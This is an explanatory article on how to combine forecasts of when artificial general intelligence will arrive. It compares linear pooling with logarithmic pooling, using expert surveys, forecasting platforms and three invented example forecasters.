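# Combining AGI arrival forecasts from surveys, platforms and insiders

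## What is being combined when AGI forecasts are pooled?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most or all of the intellectual work that people do. Many groups publish forecasts of when it will arrive, including AI researchers answering surveys, users of forecasting websites, panels of experts, and the heads of AI companies. Their forecasts range from next year to the next century. Pooling combines several of these forecasts into one by a stated rule, such as taking an average.

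Ideally, each forecast in the pool is an arrival distribution rather than a single date. This is a probability distribution over when AI reaches a stated milestone, including any probability that it never does.

### One forecast, written three ways

A forecast can be written as a list of cumulative probabilities, each giving the chance that AGI has arrived by a given time. A hypothetical forecaster who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within eight years, but is otherwise very unsure about the timing, might assign 8% by year 2, 32% by year 5, 50% by year 8, 59% by year 10, 82% by year 20 and 97% by year 50.

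The slope of that cumulative curve is the density, which is the probability per unit of time around each moment. Here it peaks at about 8% per year near the end of year 3, then falls to 5% at year 8 and 1.3% at year 20.

A quantile is the time by which the curve reaches a given probability. This forecaster's 25% quantile (the lower quartile) is 4.1 years, the 50% quantile (the median) is 8 years and the 75% quantile (the upper quartile) is 15.7 years.

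All three forms contain the same information, but a single number taken from one of them loses some of it. This forecaster could honestly answer "when do you expect AGI?" with 3 years (the mode, or peak of the density), 8 years (the median) or 13 years (the mean). People do mix these up. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presented a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and many readers took that year for a central estimate. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

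The form of a forecast also determines what can be averaged. *Opinion Pooling*, a 2024 introduction to the subject by Elkin and Pettigrew, covers only the pooling of probabilities. Elkin and Pettigrew would combine two people's estimates of a distance by first pooling their probabilities for the possible distances and then taking the expected value. People who combine AGI timelines often average the dates directly.

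### Odds, log odds, Bayes factors and weights

Some pooling rules combine odds instead of probabilities. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1−p), and the log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Probability | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | −4.60 |
| 20% | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 4 | 1.39 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 |

On the log odds scale, a change of one percentage point is larger near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Moving from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the log odds, while moving from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. A near-certain forecast therefore has much more influence on an average of log odds than on an average of probabilities.

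Odds also make it easy to track evidence. A Bayes factor is the number by which a piece of evidence multiplies the odds. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to AGI by some year, then sees a test result that is three times as likely if AGI is coming by that year as if it is not. The odds go from 0.25 to 0.75, which is a probability of 43%. In log odds, the same update adds ln 3, or 1.10.

A source's weight is how much it counts in the combined forecast. Weights are usually non-negative numbers that sum to one. Three equally trusted sources get 1/3 each, but if one is trusted twice as much as each of the others, the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

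### What the sources deliver

Few sources hand over a whole arrival distribution.

A survey of researchers collects a few points from each respondent, either years for given probabilities or probabilities for given years. The main one is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) treats ESPAI's 2023 round as the most recent large survey available in early 2026. That round's median forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. AI Impacts fits a curve to each respondent's points and then combines the curves, so the 2047 figure already depends on a pooling rule.

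A forecasting platform lets each user enter a probability curve and publishes a crowd curve. About 1,900 people have answered the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised*, and in late 2026 the crowd estimate was 15 April 2030.

Surveys of expert panels can ask for quartiles. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, the median expert on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does arrive by then, the median expert gave 2050 as the median year, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065.

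People inside AI companies mostly give a date or a range in an interview. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese report of his interview with the *Wall Street Journal*. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also gave a probability in his February interview. Fortune (2026) quoted him as believing that a "country of geniuses" in a data center could exist in one to two years, and *On Dwarkesh Patel’s 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the same interview, reports that he put the chance at 90% within ten years. A few people, such as the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, publish a full probability curve.

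Amodei's 90% can be used in a pool, but many different probability distributions are consistent with it. If the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, then 90% within ten years implies a median of 2.8 years. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the median is 5.3 years. Saying it "could" happen in one to two years doesn't determine the distribution, since "could" may mean a probability of 10% or 60%. Anyone who pools this forecast has to assume a distribution, so the pooled result partly reflects their own guess.

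It's also not obvious who should get the most weight. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds a problem with each group. Company leaders see the next generation of systems first but have reasons to hype them. Published researchers understand the technology but have no particular skill at forecasting, and their survey answers have tended to be too pessimistic. Forecasters with good records earned them on near-term political and economic events, so those records may not show how well they can predict a radically new technology decades out.

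### When forecasts are comparable

The forecasts above are not ready to pool, because they concern different events.

LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Its panelists forecast when more than half of them will agree that such a system exists. Hassabis uses the term for a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. The Metaculus question sets four conditions, including general robotic abilities. 80,000 Hours considers it both too strict, because robots lag behind, and too lax, because it doesn't require long-running independent work or new scientific insight. *Forecasting AGI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests that different resolution criteria could also explain why Metaculus and another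 platform, Manifold, disagree.

Some people use "timelines" for forecasts of something other than a capability. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists other meanings, including the time until some effect on the physical world and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

These differences can be large. Sarma and colleagues note that in ESPAI's 2023 round, the median for full automation of labor was 2116, 69 years after the median for machines that are better at every task. They add that how a question is framed can shift answers by ten to 15 years, even under a single definition. In a mid-2026 snapshot, Metaculus had a median of September 2027 for a "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for a general one. Sarma and colleagues also find that people in the same organization, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions, so definitions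 don't explain all of the disagreement.

Forecasts for two milestones must be consistent when one milestone includes the other. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts both a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI can do the work of a Superhuman AI Researcher, so its cumulative probability should never be the higher of the two. Averaging the two probabilities does not give the probability of any particular event.

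Forecasts can also depend on conditions. Lifland and colleagues expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Comparing that forecast with one that doesn't make this assumption requires an estimate of how likely a slowdown is. If, hypothetically, AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by some year without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and a slowdown has a 25% chance, the unconditional probability is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%.

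Forecasts stated as a number of years from now also need to be converted into calendar years, because they were made on different dates. "Two to three years" from October 2026 means late 2028 to late 2029, while the "three to five years" that Hassabis gave in June meant 2029 to 2031.

An old forecast also puts some probability on years that have since passed without AGI. Correcting it means removing that probability and rescaling the rest. If F is the old cumulative curve and s the time elapsed since the forecast, the probability of arrival by a later time t becomes (F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s)). The forecaster with the eight-year median had put 16% on the first three years. If those years pass without AGI, the median wait from the new date is 6.8 years, rather than the 5 given by subtracting three from eight.

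This adjustment only removes dates that have already passed, so it can't bring a 2023 survey up to date. It leaves out what the forecasters would have learned since, which can matter much more. Kokotajlo's published curve of August 2026 gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By 10 November, after the evaluator METR had estimated how fast Anthropic was making progress, he and his co-authors all thought 2027 likely. On Metaculus, the median for general AI was 2033 in February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, and 2030 by late in the year.

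The last requirement is to account explicitly for the possibility that AGI never arrives. LEAP's median of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gives an 80% chance. The unconditional cumulative probability is F(t) = q × G(t), where q is the probability that AGI arrives and G(t) is the cumulative probability given that it does.

| Year | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Unconditional |
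|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional median is the year in which G(t) reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. Linear interpolation between 2050 and 2065 gives 2057 or 2058. The same panel's median is therefore 2050 or about 2057, depending on whether the question assumes AGI will arrive. The later figure is approximate because the 80% and the 2050 are separate medians across the panel and may not describe any one expert.

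The gap grows as q falls, and once q is below 50% there is no unconditional median. Someone who gives AGI a 45% chance of ever arriving, with a median of 2030 if it does, still puts 22.5% on AGI by 2030. That is one of the earlier forecasts, but an average of unconditional median dates would have to leave it out. The issue is tiny on Metaculus, where the crowd put only 1.7% on any date after 2199 in a February 2025 snapshot of the question opened in 2020. Averaging the Metaculus median with LEAP's 2050 mixes a nearly unconditional number with a conditional one.

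### What the pool is for

The right rule for combining forecasts depends on the purpose, even when the forecasts are comparable. Elkin and Pettigrew conclude that no single strategy works for every occasion. In their opening example, three epidemiologists put the chance of eradicating polio by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. Someone might want to report those views to a policymaker, use them to revise their own opinion, or make a decision on the group's behalf. The main uses of pooled AGI forecasts are summarizing opinion, forming a belief and planning.

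A summary should accurately reflect what people think. If two experts both say 80%, the summary is 80%, regardless of whether they are right or where they got that number.

Someone using expert forecasts to form their own belief needs to know whether the experts relied on the same evidence. Suppose two experts both started at 50% and each reached 80% through separate evidence. Each expert's evidence has a Bayes factor of 4, so a listener who also starts at 50% should multiply the two factors, which gives odds of 16 to 1 and a probability of 94%. If both experts instead read the same report, the listener has only one factor of 4 and should move to 80%. The average forecast is 80% in both cases, so it can summarize the experts' views well and still be the wrong probability for the listener to adopt.

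Planners have to prepare for more than the most likely arrival date. Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat AGI forecasts as defense planners treat contingencies, preparing for those that are plausible and consequential without waiting for agreement on the odds. Mowshowitz similarly argues that a plan is bad if it needs time beyond 2027 or has no fallback if AI takes longer. A pool that gives a sensible median but trims the early years may therefore be worse for planning than no pool.

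### Three sources to work with

Real forecasts differ in definition, date and form, which makes it hard to see what a pooling rule does on its own. Three invented sources avoid this problem because they all forecast the same milestone from the same start date and give no probability to "never".

Each source's waiting time is lognormal, meaning that its natural logarithm follows a bell curve. The standard deviation of that logarithm is 1 for all three, so each source puts about 68% on a range from its median divided by 2.7 to its median times 2.7. The medians are 4, 8 and 24 years. For a source with median m, the cumulative probability after t years is

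F(t) = Φ(ln(t/m)),

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard bell curve. The middle source is the forecaster with the eight-year median from above.

| | Short source | Middle source | Long source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% quantile | 2.0 years | 4.1 years | 12.2 years |
| Median | 4 years | 8 years | 24 years |
| 75% quantile | 7.9 years | 15.7 years | 47.1 years |
| Probability within 2 years | 24.4% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
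| Within 5 years | 58.8% | 31.9% | 5.8% |
| Within 10 years | 82.0% | 58.8% | 19.1% |
| Within 20 years | 94.6% | 82.0% | 42.8% |
| Within 50 years | 99.4% | 96.7% | 76.9% |

The numbers are round but close to actual forecasts. Four years is close to the wait the Metaculus crowd expected in 2026, and 24 years is LEAP's conditional median counted from the same year. A lognormal curve through LEAP's quartiles would have a standard deviation of about 0.8, and one through the quartiles of the mid-2026 Metaculus snapshot would have a standard deviation of about 1.3, so 1 is a fair compromise.

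At ten years the three sources' odds are 4.56, 1.43 and 0.24, and their log odds are 1.52, 0.36 and −1.45.

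## What happens when probabilities are averaged?

The simplest way to combine the three invented sources is to average their probabilities. For AGI within five years they give 58.8%, 31.9% and 5.8%, which average to 32.2%. Doing this at every date produces a whole pooled curve, the linear pool:

F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + … + wₙFₙ(t)

Here Fᵢ(t) is the cumulative probability that source i gives for time t, and wᵢ is that source's weight. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) traces the rule to a 1961 paper by the statistician M. Stone, or even to Laplace. Stone considered a group that has to make a joint decision and agrees on what it wants but not on the probabilities. The group averages its members' probabilities and picks the option with the highest expected value.

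Linear pools are common in AGI forecasting. AI Impacts averages its fitted ESPAI curves, a step Adamczewski (2024) discusses in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*. Epoch AI has used weighted averages to combine published models with personal judgments.

With equal weights, the three sources give this pool:

| | Short source | Middle source | Long source | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
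| Within 2 years | 24.4% | 8.3% | 0.6% | 11.1% |
| Within 5 years | 58.8% | 31.9% | 5.8% | 32.2% |
| Within 10 years | 82.0% | 58.8% | 19.1% | 53.3% |
| Within 20 years | 94.6% | 82.0% | 42.8% | 73.1% |
| Within 50 years | 99.4% | 96.7% | 76.9% | 91.0% |
| Median | 4 years | 8 years | 24 years | 9.0 years |
| 80% interval | 1.1 to 14 years | 2.2 to 29 years | 6.7 to 86 years | 1.9 to 47 years |

The pool's median is close to the middle source's, but its range is much wider. The top of the 80% interval is 13 times the bottom for each source and 25 times the bottom for the pool.

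Averaging densities gives the same result as averaging cumulative probabilities, because a cumulative probability is the density added up from the start to time t, and the order of adding and averaging doesn't matter. For example, the sources' probabilities of AGI arriving between years 5 and 10 are 23%, 27% and 13%. Their average is 21%, which equals the difference between the pool's cumulative probabilities of 32% at year 5 and 53% at year 10.

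The pool is also called a mixture because sampling from it is the same as picking a source at random according to the weights, then drawing an arrival date from that source's distribution.

### The theorem behind the linear pool

A linear pool gives the same result whether an analyst pools forecasts year by year and then adds the years up into decades, or adds up each source's years first and then pools the decades. This is called the marginalization property. McConway proved in 1981 that it is equivalent to eventwise independence, which means that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the sources' probabilities for that event.

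If the pooled forecast must also match the group's opinion whenever everyone agrees, and there are at least three possible outcomes, only linear pools remain. Dietrich and List credit this theorem to McConway and to Aczél and Wagner.

The idea of the proof is short. Take three outcomes: AGI within 5 years (A), AGI in years 5 to 20 (B), and anything else (C). Let x be the list of probabilities that the sources give to A, and y the list they give to B. Independence means that some function D_A turns x into the pooled probability of A, some D_B does the same for y, and some D_AB does it for "A or B", to which the sources give x + y. The pooled numbers must add up like probabilities, so

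D_AB(x + y) = D_A(x) + D_B(y).

If all the sources hold the same distribution and it gives B no chance, then by unanimity the pool must also give B no chance. By independence, the same holds whenever all the sources give B zero, so D_B(0) = 0, and likewise D_A(0) = 0. Setting y to zero then shows that D_AB equals D_A, and setting x to zero shows that D_AB equals D_B. All three are therefore the same function D, with D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y). If such a function never goes negative, it must be a weighted sum of its inputs, and by unanimity the weights sum to one.

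With only two outcomes, y is always 1 − x, so the argument gives only D(x) + D(1 − x) = 1. Many other rules satisfy this equation, including averaging log odds. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a single yes-or-no question such as "AGI by 2030?", but it does apply to a full arrival distribution.

The weights also have to be the same for every event, or the result may not be a probability distribution, as Dietrich and List point out. This rules out using different weights for different periods, which might appeal to someone who trusts company insiders about the next few years and academics about the decades after that. For example, taking the short source's 59% for the first five years, then the long source's 37% for years 5 to 20 and its 57% for anything later, gives a total of 153%.

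*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) mostly reports medians across experts. It uses averages for questions where each expert divides 100% among several scenarios, because averages still sum to 100%.

Eventwise independence lets a group pool one event at a time, and it prevents anyone from changing the pooled probability of AGI by 2030 by adding or removing other events. But it also discards information about how events relate to each other. Suppose one source gives 80% to AGI by 2035 and 80% to a major war by then, another gives 20% to each, and both consider the two events unrelated. Their probabilities for both events happening are then 64% and 4%. The linear pool gives 50% to each event and 34% to both, rather than the 25% it would give if it also treated them as unrelated.

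Dietrich and List don't treat this as decisive, because the main alternatives to linear pooling have the same defect and some judgments of independence are accidental. They are more concerned that the rule may not properly use the information behind the opinions. They conclude that linear pooling can be defended as a fair procedure but not as a way to reach the best-supported belief, which makes it better suited to summarizing expert opinion than to deciding what to believe.

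Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, offers a different argument for using the linear pool as a summary. One natural measure of the distance between two forecasts is the squared gap between their cumulative curves, added up over all dates. The mean of a set of numbers has the smallest average squared distance to them, so the linear pool is the curve closest to the sources on average. Krüger proves this for a family of accuracy measures. That family excludes the logarithmic score, under which the closest forecast is usually the logarithmic pool, so which forecast is closest depends on how one measures distance.

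### Where the extra width comes from

The lottery makes it easy to work out how wide the pool is. Let source i have mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and let μ be the pool's mean, which is the weighted average of the μᵢ. A date X drawn from source i differs from μ by (X − μᵢ) + (μᵢ − μ). Squaring this and averaging over X gives σᵢ² + (μᵢ − μ)², because the cross term averages to zero. Averaging again over the sources gives

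total variance = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)².

The first sum is the average uncertainty within sources. The second is the disagreement between them.

The three invented sources each have a variance of 1 in log years. Their means are ln 4, ln 8 and ln 24, or 1.39, 2.08 and 3.18, which average 2.21. The squared distances from that average are 0.69, 0.02 and 0.93, and their mean, 0.54, measures the disagreement between the sources. The pool's variance is therefore 1 + 0.54 = 1.54, and disagreement makes up 35% of it.

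Another way to calculate disagreement is to multiply the squared difference between each pair of sources by both of their weights, then add up the results. The difference between the short and long sources accounts for two thirds of the 0.54.

These shares depend on the scale, so a statement like "half the variance is disagreement" needs to specify one. On a scale of ordinary years, disagreement makes up only 17% of the same pool's variance, because most of the variance comes from the long source's tail of very late dates. If a source gives some probability to "never", the variance is undefined until someone decides how to treat that probability.

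The same split also means that the pool is more accurate than its sources are on average. Suppose each forecast gets a penalty equal to its squared error. If AGI arrives within ten years, the three sources have an average penalty of 0.286, and the pool has a penalty of 0.218. If it doesn't, the figures are 0.352 and 0.284. The pool's penalty is about 0.07 lower either way, and the difference is exactly the variance of the three probabilities. Krüger shows that the result holds for the same family of accuracy measures as before. It guarantees that the pool does better, on average, than a source picked at random, but not that it beats the best source or some other pool.

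### How LEAP builds its pooled distributions

For many of its questions, LEAP asks each panelist for a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. Murphy and colleagues fit a full distribution to those three numbers, using a beta distribution when the quantity has both a lower and an upper limit, such as a percentage, and a gamma distribution when it has only one limit. They then combine all the distributions in a weighted mixture. The weights adjust the sample to match a target population, with computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy each getting a quarter of the total weight.

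Across all the questions in the first three survey rounds that let experts express uncertainty, 49% of the variance came from individual experts' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. For members of the public, only 37% came from individuals' own uncertainty.

One of these questions was what share of US work hours generative AI will assist in 2030. Taking the median across experts for each percentile gives quartiles of 9% and 28%, while the mixture's quartiles are 7.3% and 34.6%. For the share of new-drug revenue in 2040 that will come from AI-discovered drugs, the quartiles are 10% and 43% using medians, and 8.4% and 53.8% using the mixture.

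The quartiles of the Forecasting Research Institute panel's AGI forecast, 2039 and 2065, are medians of the individual experts' quartiles, so they describe a typical expert's uncertainty and leave out most of the disagreement between experts. Averaging the same experts' probability curves would probably give a wider range.

Any such mixture is also weakest in the tails, where planners most want to use it. Three quartiles don't directly show how an expert's probability is spread within the earliest or latest quarter of the distribution, so the shape of the tails comes from the choice of curve. Murphy and colleagues warn that their results may be less reliable in the tails. If someone built an AGI mixture from quartiles like LEAP's, its probability for the next two or three years would mostly reflect the choice of curve.

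### The case for a broad distribution

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2026 that people should hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones. He argued that well-informed people from different fields hold very different views, so anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that their peers are almost certainly wrong. He also argued that individual forecasters are already very unsure. His main example was Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines. Kokotajlo's forecast at the time for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks had a median of 2030, but its 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050.

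These are the two terms of the variance formula. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each published a curve for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Ord thought a mixture of the three would be a reasonable choice, which fits the formula. Ord's own forecast, for AI powerful enough to transform civilization, had a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. That interval is proportionally even wider than the one for the pool of the three invented sources.

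Adopting the linear pool would widen the middle source's forecast in both directions. Its probability of AGI within two years would rise from 8% to 11%, and its probability of a wait longer than 50 years would rise from 3% to 9%.

The argument shows that a narrow forecast is hard to defend, but it is less helpful for deciding which mixture to use. Using three experts and weighting them equally is a choice, and other choices can give different results. In the invented example, dropping the source with long timelines raises the five-year probability from 32% to 45%. The 2023 curves were also old by 2026, and Ord noted that Kokotajlo had since moved his forecast later and Erdil had moved his earlier.

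### Is the pool too wide?

The best-known objection to linear pools is that they are underconfident even when every source is calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if, for instance, the events they give 80% happen about 80% of the time. The two experts who each moved from 50% to 80% on separate evidence can both be calibrated, but their average stays at 80% when the combined evidence supports 94%.

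Averaging whole distributions causes the same problem, in the form of too much spread. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, cite a 2004 proof by Hora that any nontrivial mixture of two calibrated density forecasts is uncalibrated, and show that linear pooling tends to increase dispersion. Krüger finds that the amount of underconfidence depends on how much the sources disagree. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote, saying that their mixture isn't necessarily the most accurate way to combine the panel.

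Ideally one would combine the evidence itself and make a single forecast from it. Gneiting and Ranjan quote earlier authors who say this almost never works in practice, for reasons that include company confidentiality and experts' inability to say exactly what their intuitions rest on. Both problems are familiar in AGI forecasting.

Statisticians have corrections, such as the beta-transformed linear pool, which runs the pooled cumulative probability through a second curve with two adjustable parameters. Setting both to 2, as an illustration, lowers the invented pool's five-year probability from 32% to 24% and its chance of a wait beyond 50 years from 9% to 2%. Someone has to choose the parameters, though. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) estimates them from training data, which weather forecasters have plenty of, but there is no record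 of past AGI arrivals to estimate them from.

Defenders of the linear pool answer that the extra width is right when any one source may be badly wrong. Suppose exactly one of the three invented sources is correct, and nobody knows which. The pool's 80% interval has an 89% chance of containing the arrival date if the middle source is correct, 77% if the short one is, and 74% if the long one is. These average to 80%, so the pool is perfectly calibrated. If the long source were correct, the short source's 80% interval would have a 30% chance of containing the date.

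Whether the linear pool is too wide therefore depends on why the sources differ. It is too wide if each source is calibrated and has its own evidence, but it may be about right if they have much the same evidence and rely on conflicting models of AI progress. Gneiting and Ranjan add that the sources may each be overconfident, in which case the extra spread corrects for this. They think this helps explain why linear pools have done so well in practice.

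For AGI, the second and third explanations look more plausible than the first. Sarma and colleagues observe that people in the same organization draw very different conclusions from the same data, which suggests that they are using conflicting models. Still, company staff see unreleased systems, and where their forecasts depend on what they have seen, a plain average gives their evidence too little weight.

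### New evidence and very small probabilities

A linear pool with fixed weights also gives different answers depending on whether new evidence is applied before or after averaging. Suppose the ten-year probabilities are 82%, 59% and 19%, and everyone receives evidence with a Bayes factor of 3 in favor of AGI by then. Updating the pooled 53.3% gives 77.4%. Updating each source first gives 93.2%, 81.1% and 41.4%, which average to 71.9%. Dietrich and List discuss the requirement that the order shouldn't matter, known as external Bayesianity, which linear pools typically don't meet.

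The defense is that the weights should change with the evidence. If the pool represents uncertainty about which source is right, evidence that the short source considered more likely than the others did should increase that source's weight. In this example, Bayes' theorem moves the weights from a third each to 43%, 35% and 22%, and the weighted average of the updated probabilities is then 77.4%, matching the other route. If three years pass without AGI, the short source's weight should instead fall to 25% and the long source's should rise to 40%. People who average new forecasts with equal weights each year skip this reweighting.

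Averaging also makes it hard for a very small probability to affect the result. The long source gives AGI within two years a 0.6% chance. If it gave one in a million instead, the pool would drop only from 11.1% to 10.9%. The short source's 24.4% keeps the pool above 8% however low the other two probabilities are.

Whether that is a flaw depends on why the source gives such a small probability. If its near-certainty rests on decisive information, such as news that the only company close to AGI has just lost its data centers, averaging wastes that information. If it rests on a theory about how AI develops, the chance that the theory is wrong is much higher than one in a million. AGI forecasts mostly rest on such theories, so a planner who wants to keep early arrival under consideration has good reason to prefer averaging, which doesn't let one confident skeptic rule it out.

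## What happens when log odds are averaged?

At ten years, the log odds of the three invented sources are 1.52, 0.36 and −1.45. Their average is 0.14, which is a probability of 53.6%, almost the same as the linear pool's 53.3%. The two results are much further apart at two years, when the sources give 24.4%, 8.3% and 0.6%. Averaging their log odds then gives 5.4%, about half the linear pool's 11.1%.

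Averaging log odds is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. With weights that sum to one, the rule is

ln(p/(1−p)) = w₁ ln(p₁/(1−p₁)) + … + wₙ ln(pₙ/(1−pₙ))

Averaging log odds gives the logarithmic pool for a yes-or-no event. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, give the example of two equally weighted experts who say 0.1% and 50%. Their odds are about 0.001 and 1, with a geometric mean of about 0.032, which gives a pooled probability of 3%. The linear pool gives 25%. Neyman and Roughgarden find 3% more sensible if both experts are calibrated, because a calibrated expert needs very strong evidence to say 0.1%, while the expert at 50% has no evidence either way.

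With more than two outcomes, the logarithmic pool raises each source's probability for an outcome to the power of that source's weight, multiplies the results together, and then rescales the products so that they sum to one. Suppose one expert nearly rules out the first of three outcomes and another nearly rules out the second, each giving 0.04% to the outcome they doubt and 49.98% to each of the others. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool gives the third outcome a probability of 94.6%, compared with 50% under the linear pool.

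### Updating before or after pooling

Unlike the linear pool, the logarithmic pool gives the same answer whether forecasts are updated on new evidence before or after averaging. Pooling the same ten-year forecasts as before gives odds of 1.15. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 3 in favor of AGI by then triples those odds to 3.46, a probability of 77.6%. Updating each forecast before pooling gives the same result, because tripling every source's odds also triples their geometric mean.

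This property is called external Bayesianity. It holds only if the weights sum to one and the sources agree on the Bayes factor. If the weights had a different sum, the pool would count the new evidence more or less than once. For example, pooling by multiplication gives every source a weight of one, so it counts the evidence once per source.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, point out that rules other than the logarithmic pool also have this property, though people sometimes say otherwise. The median is one example. Tripling everyone's odds doesn't change who is in the middle, so the median goes from 58.8% to 81.1% in either order.

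### An average of the evidence

Evidence adds to a forecaster's log odds. If all the forecasters started at 50%, where the log odds are zero, each one's log odds measure their total evidence. Averaging the log odds therefore averages the evidence, as Neyman and Roughgarden explain.

Averaging the log odds of the two experts who each reached 80% on separate evidence gives 80%, the same as the linear pool. Adding up their evidence would give 94%.

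In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg calculate how much evidence the logarithmic pool loses. Suppose two people start with the same opinion about how biased a coin is. One sees 70 heads in 100 flips, and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. Together they have seen 100 heads in 200 flips, which suggests a fair coin. Averaging their probability curves gives a curve with two humps. The logarithmic pool has a single hump in the right place, but it is too wide, because it matches what either person would believe after seeing 50 heads in 100 flips. The pool therefore uses half of the combined data. By the same algebra, a pool of three equally weighted sources would use a third.

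If the sources all saw the same data, averaging their log odds loses nothing, because it counts that data once. Whether the logarithmic pool is too cautious for AGI forecasts therefore depends on how much evidence the sources share.

### The closest distribution, by one measure

The logarithmic pool is also the distribution that is closest to the sources on average, if distance means Kullback–Leibler divergence. For distributions P and Q, this is

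D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

Suppose a forecaster receives a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Then D(P‖Q) is the average extra penalty for reporting Q when outcomes follow P. Neyman and Roughgarden credit Abbas (2009) with the result that the logarithmic pool minimizes the average divergence to the sources.

To prove this, let G(x) be the weighted geometric mean of the sources' probabilities for x, before rescaling, and let Z be the sum of G(x) over all x. Combining the logarithms turns the weighted average of the D(P‖Pᵢ) into Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/G(x)). Since G is Z times the logarithmic pool, this equals D(P‖pool) − ln Z. Only D(P‖pool) depends on P, and it is smallest, at zero, when P is the pool. For the experts at 0.1% and 50%, the average divergence is 0.32 for the logarithmic pool and 0.65 for the linear pool.

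Reversing the order of P and Pᵢ, so that the average of D(Pᵢ‖P) is minimized, gives the linear pool instead. D(P‖Pᵢ) is very large when the pool gives substantial probability to a date that source i almost rules out, so the logarithmic pool gives little probability to any date that even one source almost rules out. D(Pᵢ‖P) is very large when the pool almost rules out a date to which source i gives substantial probability, so the linear pool keeps some probability on every such date.

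The logarithmic pool also has a guarantee under the logarithmic penalty, like the linear pool's under squared error. If AGI arrives within ten years, the three sources' average penalty is 0.795 and their logarithmic pool's is 0.624. If it doesn't, the figures are 0.938 and 0.767. The improvement is 0.171 either way, and Neyman and Roughgarden prove that no other forecast guarantees a larger improvement over trusting an expert picked at random.

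### Two logarithmic pools for one timeline

Unlike the linear pool, the logarithmic pool of a timeline depends on whether it combines densities or cumulative probabilities.

One option is to take the geometric mean of the odds implied by the sources' cumulative probabilities, separately for each year. The result is a valid cumulative curve because each source's log odds never fall over time, so neither does their average.

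The other option is to multiply whole densities:

f(t) = c × f₁(t)^w₁ × … × fₙ(t)^wₙ

Here c is the constant that rescales the total probability to one. *Choosing the weights for the logarithmic pooling of probability distributions* (De Carvalho, Villela and colleagues, 2018) shows that the total before rescaling can't exceed one, so a suitable c exists as long as the sources' distributions overlap.

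| | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds at each year | Density pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 2 years | 11.1% | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| Within 5 years | 32.2% | 25.7% | 27.3% |
| Within 10 years | 53.3% | 53.6% | 53.5% |
| Within 20 years | 73.1% | 79.7% | 78.3% |
| Within 50 years | 91.0% | 96.2% | 95.5% |
| Median | 9.0 years | 9.2 years | 9.2 years |
| 80% interval | 1.9 to 47 years | 2.7 to 31 years | 2.5 to 33 years |

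The two logarithmic pools are close to each other here, and both are much narrower than the linear pool. The logarithm of a bell curve is a parabola, and an average of parabolas is another parabola, so the density pool of three lognormal sources is also lognormal. Its median is the geometric mean of 4, 8 and 24 years, and its standard deviation in log years is 1, the same as each source's. Disagreement between the sources can move the density pool's center but doesn't widen it. The width would be the same if the medians were 1, 8 and 96 years.

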